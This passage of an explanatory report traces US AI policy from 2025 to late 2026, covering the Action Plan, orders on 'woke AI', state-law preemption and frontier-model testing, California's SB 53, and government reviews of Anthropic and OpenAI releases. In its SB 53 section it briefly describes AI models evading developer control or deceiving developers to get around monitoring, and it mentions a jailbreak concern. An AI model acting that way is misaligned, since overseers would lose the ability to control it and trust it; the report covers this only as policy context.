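The terms "discrimination" and "civil rights" do not appear in the plan, though its section on scientific data promises to protect "individual rights" and privacy. The plan most directly affects Biden's work on fairness by instructing NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

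The White House put this instruction in a section on free speech, and said the AI the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It did not argue that misinformation was harmless, or that AI systems no longer treated people unfairly.

The instruction also doesn't mention bias or discrimination, so it is narrower than it first appears. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) includes a provision on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, which concerns who takes part in managing an organisation's AI risks. NIST could delete that provision and still advise employers to check whether a hiring tool makes more mistakes about women than about men. It might not, because an official ordered to remove "equity" may prefer to remove too much.

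NIST was slow to act. In July 2026 its online text, which dated from the Biden era, still told organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. In August, more than a year after the White House gave the instruction, a notice on NIST's website cited it and said that a revised version was "in progress".

On consumer protection, the plan recommended reviewing every investigation the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden, to make sure that none rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended reviewing the commission's final orders and settlements and, where appropriate, seeking to change or cancel them. Companies that had already lost or settled a case might escape some of their obligations.

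### Trump's speech and the order on "woke AI"

Trump launched the plan on the evening of 23 July at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted it, according to GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure*. Trump thanked Sacks, who had signed the plan, for organising the event with "his colleagues" at the podcast, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025).

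Trump spoke for about 54 minutes, starting with a trade deal with Japan. On AI, he promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world and said that too much regulation would "kill the source of American genius". According to Fox News (2025), he accused Biden of wanting to lose the race. He also asked for a new name for artificial intelligence because he didn't like "anything that's artificial". The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* quotes him as adding, "I actually mean that", and he ordered the change fourteen months later.

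Trump signed three executive orders that evening. Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, connects them to the plan's main themes. One speeds up permits for data centres and replaces Biden's order on AI infrastructure. Another, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), promotes exports of American chips, models and applications. In it, he said other countries should adopt American technology, standards and "governance models" to secure "our continued technological dominance".

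The third order, which Trump issued as Executive Order 14319, is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told the audience, "Once and for all, we are getting rid of 'woke'," and they applauded (Michigan Public, 2025).

Under the order, agency heads may buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the models meet two principles: "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The budget office was to write guidance that accounted for technical limits and allowed exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

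Trump described diversity, equity and inclusion as an "existential threat to reliable AI", in a passage quoted in the Meltzer Center's guide to the order. People who worry about AI safety often use "existential" for the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's definition of the threat covers distorting facts about race or sex, changing how often a model shows people of different races, building in concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and discriminating by race or sex. The plan left out discrimination, but the order, issued the same day, treated it as something that diversity programmes cause.

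This order comes closer than anything else Trump's officials published that day to a rule about what an AI model may say. It binds agencies, and reaches companies only if they want to sell to the government. But a developer that sells similar models to agencies and the public may find it simpler to change both. The order fits poorly with the plan's promise to free companies from red tape, because each developer has to satisfy whoever decides which answers are neutral.

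Officials applied the idea to foreign models as well. Under the plan, CAISI is to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In the Bletchley declaration of 2023, "alignment" had meant that a system follows human intentions. Sacks likewise spoke of the need to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI" in the White House (2025) release on the plan. Trump's officials were willing to name political control of what AI tells people as a danger in both cases.

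### How people received the plan

Businesses praised the plan, and the White House collected their statements in a document that the American Presidency Project preserves. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and liked its focus on the "positive benefits of AI". The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, supported the proposals on infrastructure, permits and training.

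Some critics thought the plan favored business. Goldman (2025), in Fortune's *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described ethics and safety as "left behind". *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025), carried by the Houston television station site Click2Houston, said in its headline that the plan "leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas". Michigan Public also reported objections to the influence of industry insiders.

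The plan met some of the requests that companies had made in their March submissions. Meta had asked for support for open models, which the plan gives. Anthropic had wanted tighter export controls, and the plan proposes better enforcement and new controls on parts for chip-making machines. OpenAI and Google had asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, but the plan only recommends limiting some federal funding for states with strict AI laws. OpenAI had also asked for the right to train on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright, the main subject of the public's comments.

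The companies got much, but not all, of what they wanted, including the government testing of dangerous capabilities that Google and Anthropic had requested. A plan can borrow heavily from industry and still contain useful safeguards, at least where a company thinks the safeguard is in its interest. The companies' submissions are less helpful for identifying safeguards that no company requested.

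Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) identified six areas of the plan in which the White House had offered "forward-thinking policies" to increase oversight and reduce risk. ARI was most impressed by the planned research on interpretability, control and robustness, because it regarded a model that even its creators cannot explain as a serious national security risk.

This research gets one of the plan's 30 sections, with three recommendations and no budget. ARI therefore exaggerated when it placed a call for "major investment" in the research "at the heart" of the plan. But it was right that someone who searched the plan only for the word "safety" would miss the section.

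The legal scholar Abiri was more worried about the tools that governments were giving up. He listed screening of DNA orders, risk evaluations of models and legal liability among the protections against the spread of biological weapons. The plan supports the first two but weakens the third by telling officials to reconsider the Federal Trade Commission's theories of liability. He also argued that only regulation, such as checks on where content comes from, could meaningfully suppress large-scale misinformation, but the plan moves away from such regulation.

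### Progress after a year

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center think tank, counted 103 recommendations. Agencies had responded with requests for information, model evaluations, new standards, grants and executive actions. *One Year Later*, a July 2026 review by the trade publication GovCIO Media, found that "several" recommendations had become working programmes. A request for information achieves much less than a working programme, so simply counting the agencies' responses would overstate how much of the plan was complete.

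DARPA's research programme was among the items that had started, and it didn't require imposing a rule on anyone. The DNA requirement needs someone to write a rule and enforce it on universities, which may partly explain the delay. But difficulty is not the whole explanation, because NIST had also not finished editing its own voluntary framework, which Trump's officials plainly wanted done.

Events also changed the government's priorities. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026), a comment for the news service MLex, says the plan's emphasis on national security seemed "prescient" after big advances in AI's ability to hack and to act on its own. It also reports that the White House had since departed from the plan in dealing with security vulnerabilities, and that this was adding to market uncertainty.

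## December 2025: the order against state AI laws

The AI rules that Trump attacked earlier in 2025 were mostly federal, and he or his officials could cancel many of them. He had no such power over state laws. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, put financial pressure on the states that had passed them, and draft a federal law to override the state laws. Some of the laws at risk dealt with the gravest dangers that Biden's officials had included under "safety".

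When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and agencies sometimes can by making rules under one. A president cannot do it just by signing an order, so Trump first looked to Congress.

### Congress declines to suspend state laws

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's 2025 budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, sponsored a version that put states' federal internet grants at risk. Some Republicans objected to that threat and thought their states already had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that others worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

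Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

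The moratorium had more support than the 99-1 vote suggests. Trump's advisers Kratsios and Sacks had both supported it, and it was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Once the compromise had failed, senators who liked the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it.

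Opponents of the moratorium also talked about American leadership. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the amendment to remove it with Blackburn. In the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said that removing the moratorium would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

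Three weeks later, the Action Plan recommended limiting some federal funding for states with strict AI laws. In November, Republicans in Congress were looking for support for another ban, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That effort failed too, and Trump signed his order the next month.

### What Trump ordered

Trump began the order by saying that American leadership in AI would promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, 2025). He described a race with adversaries for "supremacy" and said that to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

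Trump made three complaints about state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups; some states regulate beyond their own borders; and some laws require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. As an example of the third, he cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force a model to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. He was now applying "ideological bias", a term from his January order, to a civil-rights law.

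Trump did not name a product that a state law had delayed or estimate the cost of compliance. The complaint about start-ups is plausible, but its strength depends on which companies a law covers.

The order repeats the January goal of sustaining and enhancing "global AI dominance", and adds that the country should do so "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump then gave officials several ways to pursue that policy:

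- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the policy. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.
- **A list of state laws.** The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" laws. It had to include any that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
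- **Federal money.** States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws or not enforcing them.
- **Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers.
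- **Legislation.** Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a recommendation to Congress for a single federal framework.

In January, Trump had used dominance as the test for Biden-era federal agency rules. Now he used it to choose which state laws to target. But a judge cannot strike down a state law for obstructing dominance, so the task force still needed an argument based on the Constitution or federal law. The threat to broadband money was also legally awkward, because the Senate had just rejected a moratorium that used internet grants as leverage.

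### Child safety and frontier safety

Trump used the word "safety" once in the order, in a list of subjects that the proposed federal law should leave to the states. The list covers "child safety protections", most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. It also allows for "other topics", but does not name laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

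The administration still used the word "safety". Trump had also put it in the title of his May 2025 order on biological research. He was willing to protect state laws in the name of safety when they covered children, but not when they covered weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

He did not explain the difference. Politics was probably part of the reason, since child safety had been one of Blackburn's main objections to the moratorium. Child safety laws also tend to govern how a finished product interacts with users, whereas frontier laws regulate how companies build and test their most advanced models, the part of the industry that Trump considered a race.

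The exemption for child safety is also narrow. It limits only what Sacks and Kratsios could propose to Congress, and does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House did say it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

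### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's order.

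SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), limits this to incidents in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
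- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in Biden's order. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

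Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

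Like Biden's order, SB 53 does not require a licence or let officials block a release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as choosing transparency over limits on what models can do. SB 53 goes further than Biden's order by making companies publish much of the information, and it puts much more emphasis on loss of control.

Trump's order names Colorado's law but not SB 53, and his complaints fit SB 53 much less well. SB 53's rules for developers do not mention discrimination or require a model to change its answers, so his objection about ideological bias does not apply. His concern about start-ups is also weak here, because very few could afford to train a model above the law's threshold, and those that did would be exempt from its heaviest duties.

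The complaint about a patchwork is more serious. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois followed in 2026 and added a requirement for independent audits. SB 53 itself overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risk that California's cities and counties had adopted since the start of 2025, apparently to avoid a patchwork within the state.

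George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which could make the three states' laws a de facto national standard. That would weaken the complaint that companies face fifty different sets of rules, but strengthen the complaint that states are regulating beyond their borders.

The best legal argument against SB 53 is probably the order's point about disclosure. A court might find that forcing a company to publish its views on catastrophic risk violates the First Amendment. But the law lets companies withhold trade secrets and information whose release could harm cybersecurity or national security, and Trump did not claim that all required disclosure is unconstitutional.

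Trump never discussed the dangers that SB 53 addresses, even to argue that they were remote or that a federal agency already had them under control. SB 53 would let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict, if the state approves them. In December 2025, frontier developers had no general federal duty of that kind, because Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement and not replaced it.

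Some conservatives supported the states' approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

Anthropic (2025) had endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It preferred federal rules but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In an October post, its co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

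Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing". In Paris, Vance had made the general argument about incumbents without naming a company.

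Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer reply on 21 October, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and its praise for the Action Plan. He said Anthropic wanted a national standard and had opposed the ten-year moratorium because it offered no federal alternative. He also said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue threshold to protect them. He argued that selling advanced chips to China threatened American leadership far more than one state law did.

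Amodei was slightly wrong to say that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information and report incidents. His main point holds, since these duties are light and would apply to few start-ups.

Sacks could still be partly right about Anthropic's interests. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little, and it would stop large rivals from saving money by dropping their frameworks. But that would be an advantage over other large developers. Sacks also exaggerated the company's influence. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, and one AI company is unlikely to have been behind most of this opposition.

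Amodei also barely mentioned the dangers that SB 53 was meant to prevent. He defended the safety law mostly by talking about the administration's own concerns, such as American leadership, competition with China and the needs of start-ups. Sacks was still accusing him of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

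### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendations to Congress that Trump had ordered, titled *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The document is only a few pages long and has seven parts, the first on protecting children. It uses "dominance" three times, once in a heading, and never uses "safety", even in the part on children.

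Although the word "safety" was missing, the White House still wanted Congress to require AI services likely to be used by minors to check users' ages and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also wanted parents to have more control over their children's accounts.

For frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for "potential concerns" in consultation with developers. The recommendation would not require developers to test, report or publish anything. It appears in a section on communities, between recommendations on scams aimed at older people and grants for small businesses.

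The White House also wanted to stop states from filling that gap. Under its framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because of its effects on foreign policy and national security, and they could not punish developers when someone else used a model to break the law. A federal law based on this framework would probably end most of SB 53. Amodei had asked for a national standard to replace state rules, but the framework would remove state rules on catastrophic risk without setting a national standard.

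Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) explains that the framework did not change the law. The technology industry praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that the effort could fail because Congress lacked consensus.

### Preemption in late 2026

Members of Congress began to offer preemption in exchange for safety rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of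 advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and prominent members of both parties criticised it.

A Senate draft in September went much further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Cantwell published her own framework on catastrophic risks. These were all still proposals.

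States meanwhile passed more laws. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, so states had retreated somewhat on discrimination, but they were pressing ahead on catastrophic risk and chatbots for children. On 1 December, a technology trade group still described state regulation as expanding (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

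The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state or withheld money under the order. In August the Justice Department supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Minnesota law banning AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case, rather than suing Minnesota itself. The filing is in tension with the March framework, in which the administration praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act for protecting children and adults from deepfake abuse.

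On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI's suit relied on the First Amendment, so even a victory would not have settled whether federal AI policy can displace state law.

States could also use laws that aren't specific to AI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They alleged that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The March framework would leave such general consumer protection laws in place.

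## June 2026: testing frontier models in the name of cybersecurity

The White House's AI recommendations to Congress in March 2026 did not include a requirement to test frontier models. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Biden had required developers to share test results in the name of safety, but Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. Trump's order is mainly about hacking and does not contain the word "safety".

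### Mythos and the search for a response

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Instead, Anthropic shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and its other users.

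A year earlier, the Commerce Department had told its testing centre to focus on "demonstrable risks". Mythos posed such a risk, so officials could worry about it without accepting any forecast about future systems.

By early May, the Office of the National Cyber Director had held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the dangers. It was also discussing a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a "sharp change". The department already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from the Biden administration.

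Lennett (2026) recalled in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had publicly compared their idea to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, so the comparison implied a power to refuse approval.

### The order Trump refused to sign in May

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

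David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly told him that people in the industry worried a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice. Lennett also reports pressure from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

One person involved dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a scornful name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Lennett attributes the remark to Sacks, while Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute it to an unnamed source. The draft was about cybersecurity and was presented that way, but opponents still treated it as a safety measure.

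Trump's supporters were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's political movement had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it "nearly identical" to the draft that Politico had published. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) found two notable differences:

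- **Time.** The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other partners. The signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14.
- **The Commerce Secretary.** The draft told the agencies in charge to consult the director of NIST. The signed order routes that consultation through the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. It adds that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for a clause against licensing. But that clause was already in the May draft, so it cannot explain why Trump rejected that draft but signed the later version.

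Frazier and Rozenshtein thought a ninety-day period would have been worth the delay, but they acknowledged that a company taking part would release its models later than one that did not. They also noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and doubted that the testing centre could review so many. A shorter period reduces the delay but leaves testers less time to find a flaw and developers less time to fix it.

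Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

### What Executive Order 14409 contains

Trump begins the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting America's lead to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed. He only then gives the reason for the order, which is that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

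#### Defending networks and patching software

Section 2 mostly covers the government's own computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise defending military, national security and civilian systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

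Section 2 also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and two teams may waste time scanning the same program. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

Trump put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse. The choice puzzled Frazier and Rozenshtein, who suggested it might reflect Bessent's influence. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In the White House (2026) release, Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, promised a "wartime footing" in patching vulnerabilities. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, spoke of "cementing American AI dominance for generations to come".

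#### The classified benchmark

In Section 3, which covers model testing, Trump gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting other officials, including Cairncross and Trump's science adviser.

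The order mentions NIST as a body to consult but does not mention CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST that had made the agreements with developers. Trump instead gave the central decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside government to catch mistakes. It proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department as independent assessors.

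The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition.

#### The voluntary framework

The same agencies had 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
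3. work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a period before public release. The order does not define "trusted partners" or limit how long they may have the model to themselves. In principle, the developer and the government could agree never to release it to anyone else.

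#### Limits on the government's power

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) took this to mean that agencies may not impose such requirements. But the clause says only that section 3 gives agencies no such power. It does not remove powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

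Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system here anyway, because he invoked no statute that would allow one.

Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### "Dominance", "security" and "safety"

Trump used "dominance" once, when he promised a cybersecurity effort that would enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance". In January 2025 he had presented national security as one of the benefits of dominance, but here he presented them as separate goals, which made it easier for officials to justify testing an American company's model.

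The title and the policy statement both pair "security" with "innovation". "Risk" appears only in the term "insider-risk", the danger that someone with authorised access will steal or leak something. Trump called the dangers of AI "considerations" and "threats".

The White House was less careful with its wording in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet it issued the same day as the order. The order's promise to deploy the "best and most secure technology" becomes "the best and safest tech" in the fact sheet. The change may have gone unnoticed, but it suggests that whoever wrote the fact sheet saw little difference between "secure" and "safe".

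### Compared with Biden's reporting duty

| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with no statute cited |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | A classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, self-replication | Hacking |
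| Recipient | Commerce Department | "The Federal Government", with the NSA deciding which models are covered |
| Publicity | Public rule, confidential reports | Classified benchmark and threshold; unpublished framework |

Biden's requirement was legally much stronger, but it only obliged companies to submit reports. Under Trump's framework, participating companies give officials access to their models, so officials can test them without relying on the companies' accounts.

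The new trigger also has an advantage over counting training operations, which is a crude measure because a fairly small model might be very good at hacking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order. But a company could calculate its training operations in advance, and anyone could read Biden's threshold and argue that it was too high or too low. Under Trump's order, a developer may have to ask the NSA whether a model is covered, and the public cannot judge the answer.

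The narrower list of risks matters most for loss of control, because Trump's order has no equivalent of Biden's question about whether a model could copy itself. The testing centre could still examine models for biological dangers under its separate agreements with companies, and it had instructions to do so under the Action Plan.

### Export controls and the first reviews

Neither order gave officials a power to block a release. Ten days after Trump signed his, they found one elsewhere.

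Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. By 12 June it was offline, after the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a private letter restricting foreign access to it and to Mythos 5. Schneider (2026) wrote in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent causes were a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concern about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

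OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The wider release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), these were two of the three companies whose models had gone through some form of government review by early August. Google, the third, said on 21 July that it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. All of this happened before the framework was ready, and Fable 5 had already been public for three days when the government intervened.

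The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer and made the programme "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

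The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It is more worried about who makes such decisions, because the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic and could favour one company over another without explaining why.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, since each needed the government's agreement before it could release a model widely. It is less clear whether the word applies to other developers, because a licensing system normally has rules about who must apply and what they must show, and nobody had published any.

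### A framework for companies only

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order did not make the framework classified, but the official told Axios that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

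The next day, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, described its contents from people briefed on them:

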